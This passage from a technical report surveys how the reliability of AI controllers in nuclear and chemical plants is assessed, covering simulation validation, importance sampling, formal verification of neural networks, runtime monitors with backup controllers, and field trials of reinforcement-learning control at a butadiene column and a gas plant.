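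Engineers could measure e directly by repeating simulated events at a real plant and comparing the outcomes. To show that e is below 0.001, they would need 2,995 comparisons without a dangerous disagreement, which is as many real tests as the simulator was meant to replace. Nuclear researchers have far fewer comparisons than that. Price and colleagues describe data from operating reactors as scarce and proprietary, and no full-scale demonstration plants exist for the newest designs. For lack of plant data, high-fidelity simulations have become the usual reference, so researchers often check one model against another.

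*Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for judging a simulation when measurements of its final output are missing. Analysts list everything they are unsure about, such as input values, numerical approximations and the choice of equations. They drop the items that hardly affect the result, give the rest a range, and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. If they have data for one part of the system, they use it to narrow that part's uncertainty.

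The method keeps chance variation separate from lack of knowledge throughout, so its output is a band of possible probabilities. Analysts feed this band into the plant's risk analysis. If the estimated risk stays safely within the regulator's limit, the simulation is good enough for that purpose. If not, they rank the uncertainties to decide which data to collect next.

The approach is sensible because it requires accuracy only where the plant's risk depends on it. An error of 50 degrees may be harmless in one room but decisive in another. However, Bui and colleagues say the analysis must include all the important sources of uncertainty. At Louisville, nobody had listed violent decomposition of the sugar as a possibility, so even a narrow range of results would have been wrong. The basic method also assumes that models on the same level do not affect each other, whereas an AI program, its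 operators and the plant all do.

The same laboratory, at the University of Illinois, is extending the method to AI. *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants* (Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes a fire watch in which a neural network examines camera images and alerts the control room. A fire model calculated how heat and smoke would develop in 200 scenarios, and virtual-reality software turned each scenario into 50 images. The trained network was correct on about 98.5 per cent of its validation images.

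That accuracy is measured per image, and images of the same fire don't count as independent tests, even if there are fifty of them. It also doesn't separate missed fires from false alarms. The same fire model produced both the images and their labels, so the accuracy doesn't measure how well the network performs on real smoke. Khalid and colleagues accept that real fire images would be preferable where relevant ones exist. They aim to propagate the network's uncertainty through a model of the operators and first responders who act on its alerts, and from there to the plant's risk.

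By July 2026 the method had produced detailed figures for ordinary equipment but not for AI. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, simulated 40 years of wear and repair on a pipe coupling in two emergency diesel generators. They estimated that about 0.2 per cent of failures from this cause would disable both generators, compared with 1.4 per cent for generator failures in general, based on industry data. Using this figure lowered the overall estimate by only 1.6 per cent, because the coupling accounted for one of 52 recorded failures. The largest uncertainty was how often maintenance staff would make an imperfect repair. A parallel project on AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance had not yet produced quantitative risk results.

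### Searching for rare failures

Most random tests present demands that the program handles easily. If a program fails once in 100,000 demands, a team would need to run 100,000 simulations on average to see one failure. The team can find failures faster by simulating conditions where they are more likely, for instance by making sensors stick more often, starting the reactor closer to its limits, or using an optimiser to adjust each scenario so that the reactor comes nearer to an accident.

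A search of this kind is an excellent way to find faults, but the raw failure rate means nothing as a probability. To recover one, statisticians use importance sampling, which weights each failure by how much more often the search produced that situation than the plant would:

estimated p = (1/N) Σ (probability in the plant ÷ probability in the search),

where the sum runs over the failures among N simulated demands. Suppose a stuck vent valve occurs in 1 of 1,000 real demands, and a team includes one in half of its 10,000 runs. The program fails in 50 of the 5,000 runs with a stuck valve and in none of the others. The raw rate is 0.005. But each failure carries a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001.

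The team cannot yet claim this small number for the whole system. The other 5,000 runs, which represent 99.9 per cent of real demands, had no failures, but by the earlier formula they support a claimed failure probability no lower than 0.0006 for those demands. By concentrating on the stuck valve, the team has learnt more about a rare situation than about the common ones. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the valve is stuck in 1 in 1,000 demands. If valves stick ten times as often, the contribution from stuck valves is ten times larger.

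An optimiser causes a further problem because it chooses each scenario based on the previous ones, so there is usually no simple selection probability to divide by. The team can treat the optimiser's findings as a list of faults, then draw new samples around them with known probabilities. If the optimiser finds no faults, that is only weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed a small dangerous region.

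### Reliability models for learned components

Neural networks offer another way to learn more from each test, because inputs close to a correctly classified example are often classified correctly too. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports finding no existing reliability model that used both the operating profile and evidence of robustness, meaning how well a classifier's answer survives small changes to its input. The paper's own model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, an assessor estimates how often inputs will fall there and how often the classifier will get them wrong, then multiplies the two estimates and adds up the results across all cells.

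Take a classifier that labels the state of a reactor, with just three cells.

| Reactor state | Share of inputs | Error rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 |
| Warming | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.000190 |
| Runaway | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000200 |

The total is about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 inputs, but the classifier misses one runaway in five. For a shutdown, the assessor should count only the inputs that require one, so the relevant failure probability is 0.2. The breakdown by cell shows this, whereas a single accuracy figure would hide it.

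A real plant needs far more cells. Dividing each of the 19 signals mentioned earlier into 16 bands would give about 7.6 × 10²² cells, and the assessor would need a frequency and an error rate for each one that matters. Zhao and colleagues present their model partly as a way of uncovering such difficulties. Later work, such as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), places estimates of this kind within a wider safety argument, so that a reviewer can question the profile and the error rates separately.

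### A reactor controller in 2,000 simulated runs

One recent reactor controller has enough test results to apply this arithmetic. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 360 million weights on 100,000 simulated changes of reactor power. Given a target power, the model writes six numbers that set where two groups of control rods move, when they start and how fast they go. The KOMODO simulator then calculates the final power.

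The researchers tested the model on 2,000 new cases. They counted a run as a success if the final power was within 5 per cent of the target, and as a severe failure if it was more than 10 per cent off, an error they expected to trigger protective action in a real reactor. The model succeeded in 1,947 runs and had no severe failures. One passage gives the model's worst error as under 2 per cent. That cannot be right, because 53 runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent.

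With 53 failures in 2,000 runs, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the ordinary failure rate is below about 3.3 per cent. None of the runs failed severely, so the equivalent limit for severe failures is 0.15 per cent, or about one in 670 runs. This is a respectable result for a prototype. But if a reactor changed power every day, a severe failure rate of one in 670 would place an extra demand on its safety system about every two years, and 2,000 runs are too few to rule that out.

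These limits apply only to the mix of tasks in the test. The model succeeded in every medium and large change of power but in only 86 per cent of the small ones (below 10 per cent). If nine tenths of a plant's changes were small, the overall success rate would fall from 97 to about 87 per cent. The model also failed much more often when it moved both groups of rods at the same time. It did this in only 75 runs, and just 23 of them succeeded.

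The tests were also narrow because every run began at the same power with the rods in the same positions, so only the requested power varied. Two thousand runs test that one variable thoroughly but give little evidence about other starting points. Lee and colleagues checked this by training a variant on two starting positions and running it 2,000 times from each. It succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time from the original position and 90.3 per cent of the time with the positions of the two rod groups swapped. From the swapped position, it was more than 10 per cent off in 1.8 per cent of runs, or about 36 cases, even though its training had included that position. At one power change a day, that would be six or seven severe failures a year.

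None of this measures the simulator's own error. The researchers also trained a version for a second simulator, PyRK, and it came within 1 per cent of the target more than 94 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the training method works on more than one model of a reactor, but it does not test whether either model matches a real reactor. The scoring used only the final power, so a run that overshot the target before settling there would have counted as a success.

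Lee and colleagues similarly regard their results as evidence of performance on this task and of reliability within the sampled conditions, but not of safety in deployment. They see the model as one component among independent protections. None of the runs tested the model with a failed sensor, a jammed rod or a reactor already in trouble.

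## Mathematical proof about neural network controllers

A network that passes every simulated run may still fail on an input that nobody tried. For some networks, a computer can rule this out by proving that a property holds for every input in a range. The proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so it does not depend on an operating profile. It requires an exact statement of the property, such as "whenever the reactor is more than 10 degrees above its set point, the cooling valve is at least half open".

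### Bounds and splits

Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Each max(0, z) is a ReLU unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose y sets the opening of a cooling valve, so it must never be negative. A million random tests would find no violation, but they would leave infinitely many inputs untested.

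The simplest proof method follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The lower bound combines the first unit's lowest value, which requires x₁ = 0, with the second unit's highest, which requires x₁ = 1.

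Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of the second unit gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

which is at least −0.5. This halves the shortfall but still proves nothing about the valve.

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂, and y simplifies to 2x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs zero, and y is x₁ + x₂. The inputs cannot be negative, so y cannot be negative in either case, and the property holds for every pair of inputs.

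The procedure can also show that a property is false. If the engineers had required y to stay below 1.5, the first case would have led them to the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y is 2. They can run the network on such an input and examine the result.

Proof is difficult because the number of cases may double with each unit that could be on or off, so 300 such units could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every network. Practical tools depend on tight bounds to avoid checking most of the cases separately.

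### From Reluplex to current tools

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Each neuron is supposed to output max(0, z) for an input z. Reluplex let neurons temporarily break this rule, repaired them one at a time, and split a neuron into its two cases (output 0 or output z) only when repairs kept failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The test covered ten properties. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

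Three tools have now solved all 186 of these problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best current tools first compute linear bounds for the whole network, adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. They split a unit or an input range only if these bounds don't settle the question, then compute new bounds for each part. Graphics processors handle many parts at once.

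The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94 per cent) of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights in the network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
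| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The problems for the largest network involved checking whether changes to the pixels of a particular picture could alter its classification, and in some of them only one pixel changed. A plant controller has to behave well over its whole operating range, which is a much larger set of inputs relative to the network.

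The power grid networks are the closest of these to industrial control. They predict generator settings for a given electrical load, and the tools checked how far the predictions could break limits on voltage, generation, power balance and the load on each line. Another set of problems, from Collins Aerospace, used networks that estimate a component's remaining life from its sensor readings. Some of these problems required the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading changed. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. Such a proof covers every input in a region, whereas Hartman's method of constraining a network's slopes checked only a sample of inputs.

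The tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a claimed proof. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. On the 200 problems with image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that it might not expose unsound tools.

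Ladner and colleagues' long-term remedy is to require each tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check. A plant could then rely on the result without trusting the code that found it. This would also help with AI-written tools such as Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled and no wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude did most of the work on Vibecheck, directed by two researchers over two months.

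### Closing the loop

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a proof about a network alone from a proof about the states of a plant that the network controls. The network's output changes the plant, which then supplies the network's next input, so an error too small to matter in one step may grow over a hundred steps.

A simplified stirred reactor illustrates the problem. Let x be the reactor's temperature in degrees above its set point. Each minute, the reaction's own heat adds a tenth of x. A network with two units decides how many degrees of cooling to apply:

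u(x) = max(0, 0.6x) − max(0, 0.6x − 4).

The cooling rises with the temperature until it reaches the equipment's maximum of 4 degrees a minute, at x = 6.7. The temperature one minute later is

f(x) = 1.1x − u(x).

An excess x below 6.7 degrees halves every minute. Above that, it becomes 1.1x − 4 after a minute, so it falls only if x is below 40. Above 40 degrees, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, causing thermal runaway. The engineers want to prove that a reactor starting with an excess between 0 and 20 degrees never reaches an excess of 40.

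One way to do this is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in after a given number of steps. If Xₖ is the set after k steps, the next one is

Xₖ₊₁ = {f(x) : x in Xₖ}.

The model is safe over the period if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. For this reactor, the exact sets are, in order, 0 to 20, 0 to 18, 0 to 15.8 and 0 to 13.4, so the danger decreases as the upper limit falls.

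With more states and a larger network, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so tools calculate a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If this enclosure avoids every unsafe state, the model is safe. If it includes one, the result is inconclusive, because the plant might never reach that part of the enclosure.

Enclosures tend to widen with each step because the calculation discards information about how quantities are related. Suppose a tool bounds the two parts of f(x) separately. For x between 0 and 20, the term 1.1x lies between 0 and 22 and the cooling between 0 and 4, so the tool calculates that the next temperature lies between −4 and 22. The upper bound combines the highest temperature with the cooling applied at the lowest. It then grows by 10 per cent a minute and passes 40 in the eighth minute, although the real temperature would never exceed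 20. Splitting the range at 6.7 degrees solves the problem here, because the cooling is exactly 4 throughout the upper part.

Rotation also widens enclosures. Many tools store the set of possible states as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If temperature and pressure oscillate out of step, the set turns as it moves. The smallest such box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides 1.4 times as long as the square's. Ten such turns, with a new box fitted around the previous one each time, would make the sides 32 times as long.

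*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a tool that reduces the first of these effects. It links the controller and the plant model over many steps into one graph, so it can express later states as linear functions of the starting state. Where the bounds are too loose, it can split either a unit in the controller or the range of a plant state partway through the run. Splitting intermediate states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting range. CLIPPER still reports its results as boxes, which Akinwande and colleagues think is why it did worse than a rival tool on vehicles that turn.

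### How far the closed-loop tools get

Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results of four tools on twelve benchmarks, all of them vehicles or mechanical devices rather than process plants. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | States | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 10 s | Proved by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
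| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Proved by CORA in 33 s and by CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved by CORA in 227 s, for a smaller starting range |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not settled by any tool |

In these proofs, the number of control decisions matters more than the length of time. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after cutting the starting range to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. A controller acting once a second for the 18 minutes of the Louisville accident would have made 1,080 decisions.

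The range of starting states also affects how hard a proof is. CROWN-Reach had to divide the drone's starting range into 1,024 pieces. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the drone safe only for a range a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. In the spacecraft benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft.

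Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on last year's edition of these benchmarks, using discrete-time models of the plants. It produced results for ten of the twelve problems. The unicycle problem took it 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for an older tool, OVERTVerify. It also calculated 20 steps of a twelve-state airplane model in 15 seconds, although the airplane's controller violated its specification. No tool in the comparison could determine whether the drone met its specification.

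The simplest models of a real stirred reactor have only two states, concentration and temperature, which is few enough for verification. The chemistry may still make verification difficult, because reaction rates rise roughly exponentially with temperature. If a tool slightly overestimates the temperature, it overestimates the heat by more, and the enclosure widens faster at each step. The one-state reactor above avoids this only because its heat rises linearly with temperature.

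Proofs are even less feasible for large controllers. None of the closed-loop benchmarks uses a network with more than a thousand neurons. The spacecraft's controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, has about 67,000 weights, while Lee and colleagues' language model for changing reactor power has 360 million.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps, but a plant may run for months. Engineers can cover unlimited time by finding a function whose value separates safe states from unsafe ones. A barrier function B has to meet three conditions:

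- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The plant starts where B is zero or less, and no step can take it from there to where B is positive, so it never becomes unsafe. For a plant that changes continuously, the last condition is usually that B must be falling wherever it equals zero.

For the example reactor, B(x) = x − 30 works. B is at most −10 for the starting states, which go up to 20 degrees, and at least 10 for the unsafe states, which are 40 degrees and above. If the temperature is between 0 and 30 degrees, the next temperature is between 0 and 1.1 × 30 − 4 = 29 degrees, so B stays below zero. A tool can prove this with one split and one step of the model, and the result holds for as long as the reactor runs.

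This does not show that the temperature returns to its set point. A Lyapunov function V does, because it works like a measure of distance that shrinks at every step:

V(0) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x).

For the reactor, V(x) = x² meets these conditions between 0 and 40 degrees. Starting at 20 degrees, V falls from 400 to 324 in one minute. At 41 degrees, the next temperature is 41.1, so V rises and the proof correctly fails.

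Finding such a function is harder with several state variables, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B or V. Training produces only a candidate, so a verification tool must check the conditions at every state in the region. Any counterexample can be used for further training.

The 2026 verification competition included both kinds of problem. For control tasks with two to six states, the problems' proposers supplied an initial safety certificate, similar to a barrier function, and a fine-tuned one. The three best tools proved six of the twelve certificates and refuted the other six. In the drone problems, the tools had to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases throughout a region where its value lies between two limits. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these, and they settled all 80.

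To simplify verification, the drone problems replace the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to imitate them. The controller, Lyapunov function and drone model then form a single ReLU network that ordinary tools can handle. However, the resulting proof applies only to the imitation. Extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the imitation and the equations, and extending it to a real drone would also require a bound on the difference between the equations and the drone.

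### From the model to the plant

Every closed-loop proof includes a model of the plant, and one wrong number in that model can make the conclusion false. If the reaction adds a fifth of x each minute instead of a tenth, the runaway begins at 20 degrees instead of 40. A reactor at 30 degrees would warm to 32 in a minute, although the barrier proof had shown that it would cool to 29.

Engineers can allow for such errors by adding an unknown amount of heat, w, to each step and requiring the proof to hold for every w up to some limit. With the barrier at 20 degrees, the hottest next temperature is 1.1 × 20 − 4 + w = 18 + w, so the proof holds if w is never more than 2 degrees a minute. Engineers can compare this limit with measurements, although data for checking simulators against real accidents are scarce. If they do not know about a dangerous reaction, as at Louisville, they have no sound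 basis for choosing the limit.

Timing assumptions can also change the result of a proof. In one benchmark, a network controls a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the pendulum stays within its limits. A fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues, who also modelled the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, likewise list the specification as false. The network was the same each time, so a plant needs to check that its computer samples and holds commands exactly as the proof assumes.

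The proof also assumes that the network receives the reactor's true temperature. If the sensor sticks at the set point, the network receives a reading of zero and applies no cooling. A reactor at 20 degrees then passes 40 in the eighth minute, the same result as the loose bound gave by treating cooling and temperature as unrelated. Engineers can include a limited sensor error in the proof. With no extra heat, the reactor stays at or below 20 degrees even if the sensor reads up to 16 degrees too low. But they have to state the limit in advance, and the actual error can exceed it. The same applies to a valve that does not move when the controller commands it.

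A proof about a network may not hold for the software that runs it, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each result and different programs may round differently. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one version of the software that runs the networks, because a counterexample very close to a limit could be valid in one version and invalid in another. The practical remedy is to prove a slightly stricter property than the plant needs, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. The tool PyRAT accounts for rounding itself when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes using general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, on neural networks. These tools work on program code, so their analysis can be closer to what the plant's computer executes.

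A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. In the Louisville accident, the vent valve closed while the temperature was still below its set point, and the pressure rose first, so even a correct proof about temperature would not have covered the start of the accident.

### Which objections proof removes

Proof largely answers the objection that nobody can interpret a neural network. Engineers still cannot say what a particular weight does, but they can state what the whole network will never do, and other engineers can dispute that statement. For small networks, proof also solves the problem of having too many cases to test. It gives good support for Kurd and Kelly's criterion that a network should never produce a hazardous output, provided that someone has defined which outputs are hazardous.

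A proof changes the reliability calculation but does not make the probability of failure zero. Suppose that in one demand out of 100 the reaction produces more heat than the proof allows for. The proof does not cover that demand, so by itself it supports a claimed failure probability of 0.01 and no lower. The engineers no longer need thousands of tests of the network, but they need evidence about how often the plant will leave the conditions the proof assumes.

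Mathematical proof is easiest to obtain for normal control, where the plant stays in a familiar range and engineers can measure how well the model fits. It is least useful for managing accidents, which were regulators' main worry. Engineers need a specification and a model of the damaged plant before they can use a verification tool, and the specialists who met in 1996 thought that specifying a computer solution for extreme faults might be impossible. Proof also cannot settle whose value judgements a program should follow.

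A runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the controller, can check continuously whether the plant is still inside the proved range. If the barrier proof covers 0 to 30 degrees, the monitor can hand control to a backup when the reading leaves that range. This test is more definite than judging whether a reading resembles the training data, although both fail if the sensor is stuck.

### After retraining

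Retraining invalidates the proof, because the proof applies only to particular weights. If retraining lowered the example network's maximum cooling from 4 to 2.5 degrees a minute, a reactor at 30 degrees would warm to 30.5, and the barrier would no longer hold. Ordinary tests might not reveal the change, because the network would behave as before whenever the reactor was less than about 4 degrees above its set point.

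Repeating a proof usually takes less work than repeating a test campaign, because the property and the plant model stay the same and a computer can rerun the calculation without new demands or accident data. Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, repeat verification during training. Their method gradually lengthens the period over which the controller must be provably safe, and reuses results from earlier verification runs as the weights change. On five control problems, it proved safety over periods up to about ten times longer than earlier methods could.

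Even if a retrained controller is safe, a verification tool may fail to prove it. One of the 2026 benchmarks has two controllers for the same robot, which has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The controllers have the same number of layers and neurons and differ only in training. The verification tool CORA took 2.3 seconds to prove that the controller trained to tolerate uncertain inputs was safe, but 412 seconds for the one with standard training. Another tool, JuliaReach, could not prove that the standard one was safe. A plant that retrains its controller should therefore keep the old version in service until the new proof is complete. If a controller learns continuously, it needs a new proof before each update takes effect.

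## Limiting a learned controller with a simpler safety system

Engineers can update a learned controller without a new safety proof each time if the plant's safety does not depend on it. The learned controller proposes an action, a simpler runtime monitor checks the action or the state of the plant, and a conventional controller or a shutdown takes over when a limit is near. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup. These can be very simple, such as a monitor that compares a reading with one number and a backup that fully opens a cooling valve. Retraining the learned controller does not affect the safety argument, which already covers the worst action the controller's equipment allows.

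In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trace this design to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. Aerospace engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft under the name runtime assurance. The learned controller's quality still matters, because each takeover interrupts normal operation and a late one also puts a demand on the safety system.

### Switching, correcting and optimising

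In the simplest form, switching, a monitor lets the learned controller run until a reading crosses a threshold, then disconnects it and hands control to a backup. In the stirred reactor from the discussion of proof, x is the temperature in degrees above the set point, the reaction adds a tenth of x each minute, and the equipment can remove up to 4 degrees a minute. Engineers who want to keep x at or below 30 can set the threshold at 27, because even if the controller applies no cooling just below that point, x only reaches 29.7 a minute later. The backup then applies all 4 degrees of cooling and brings x down to 28.7 over the next minute.

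A second method corrects each action as little as possible. If the learned controller asks for cooling u_L, a filter applies the value of u that minimises

(u − u_L)², subject to 1.1x − u ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 4.

At 29 degrees the reactor would reach 31.9 without cooling, so u has to be at least 1.9. If the learned controller requests 1.5, the filter raises it to 1.9, but it leaves a request for 2.5 unchanged. The learned controller can therefore stay in service up to the limit. But the filter needs an accurate model of the plant at every step. If the reaction really adds a fifth of x, setting u to 1.9 lets the temperature reach 32.9. The filter also has to look further ahead if cooling is slow to act, because by the time it predicts a dangerous temperature for the next minute, no action can change that temperature.

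In the third form, the learned part supplies a starting guess to an optimiser and never acts on the plant itself. The optimiser improves the guess and checks the resulting plan against the limits before any valve moves. A bad guess should then only add computing time.

| Form | When the learned action reaches the plant | What engineers have to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup | Until a reading crosses the threshold | The sensor, the threshold and the backup | Needs a wide margin |
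| Correcting each action | Whenever it keeps within the limits | The sensor and a short-term model of the plant | A wrong model gives a wrong correction |
| Starting an optimiser | Never directly | The sensors, the model and the optimiser | Saves much less computing time |

### How early the backup has to take over

Suppose a reactor must stay below 150 °C and its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute. The monitor needs 15 seconds to detect a problem and switch, and the backup's cooling needs another 3 minutes to take effect. In those 3.25 minutes the temperature can rise by 6.5 °C, so the takeover has to begin before the reactor reaches 143.5 °C.

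The 2 °C a minute has to be the fastest rise at any temperature up to the limit, not just at the moment of takeover. If the reaction heats the vessel by 2 °C a minute at 143.5 °C and that rate doubles with every further 10 °C, the temperature passes 150 °C after about 2.6 minutes and reaches 152 °C before the cooling takes effect.

A slow sensor reduces the margin further. A temperature probe in a thick metal sleeve warms up later than the liquid around it. Engineers describe the delay by a time constant τ, the time the reading takes to cover about 63 per cent of a sudden change. During a steady rise, the reading runs τ minutes behind the real temperature, so the monitor has to act at a reading of

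150 − 2 × (0.25 + 3 + τ).

| Sensor's time constant | Reading behind real temperature by | Takeover at a reading of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 °C | 143.5 °C |
| 15 seconds | 0.5 °C | 143.0 °C |
| 1 minute | 2 °C | 141.5 °C |
| 2 minutes | 4 °C | 139.5 °C |

If the engineers overlook a one-minute lag and leave the threshold at 143.5 °C, the real temperature at takeover is 145.5 °C and the peak is 152 °C. If the reactor normally runs at 140 °C, it could not run at that temperature with a two-minute lag, because the threshold would have to be below 140 °C.

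Lowering the threshold also causes needless takeovers. Suppose the sensor gives one reading a minute, and readings during normal operation are independent and follow a bell curve centered on 140 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. A threshold of 143.5 °C then causes a needless takeover about once in six or seven years, but one of 141.5 °C causes about 23 a day. Waiting for a second high reading would filter out most of these, but it takes another minute, so the threshold would have to drop another 2 °C, to below the normal temperature. Requiring two of three sensors to agree would add no delay, but there would still be about one needless takeover a day. The engineers would do better to install a faster sensor or faster cooling.

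### Four years at a butadiene column

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials has since taken over the business. Two valves control the liquid level in the column and the amount of waste heat it uses. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says conventional controllers could not keep both on target when the weather changed, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

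Yokogawa developed a reinforcement-learning program, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its choices to raise the score. Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so FKDPP learned on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the resulting controller against past records, including its responses when problems had occurred, and against live readings, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions satisfied them. For six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. On 17 January 2022 the controller began moving the valves itself, and ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

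The column kept its conventional protections, and according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the AI could do. The existing alarms remained active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The plant's control system still worked alongside its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Staff had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off.

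Both the decision to switch and the backup relied partly on people. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. If they had stopped it, somebody would have had to adjust two valves by hand again. Operators get less practice at this the longer the AI runs, so the backup may be weaker after four years than it was in the first month.

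Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller then handled a year of outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. By September 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Sakura.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can run a difficult process, but weaker evidence about rare failures. By the arithmetic for continuous operation, 840 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 280 hours. Four years, or about 35,000 hours, support a claim of at most one in roughly 11,700 hours, or 16 months. Demonstrating HSE's limit for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take about 34 years without a failure. Even the four-year figure is generous, because it ignores maintenance shutdowns and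 covers more than one version of the model, as a more stable version replaced the original in April 2022. The companies have not published how often the fixed rules limited the AI's actions or how often the alarms and interlocks acted. Those counts would show how much of the good record came from the model and how much from the protections around it.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several FKDPP agents were controlling this process. After the agents were trained and evaluated on a simulator, engineers introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the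 acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

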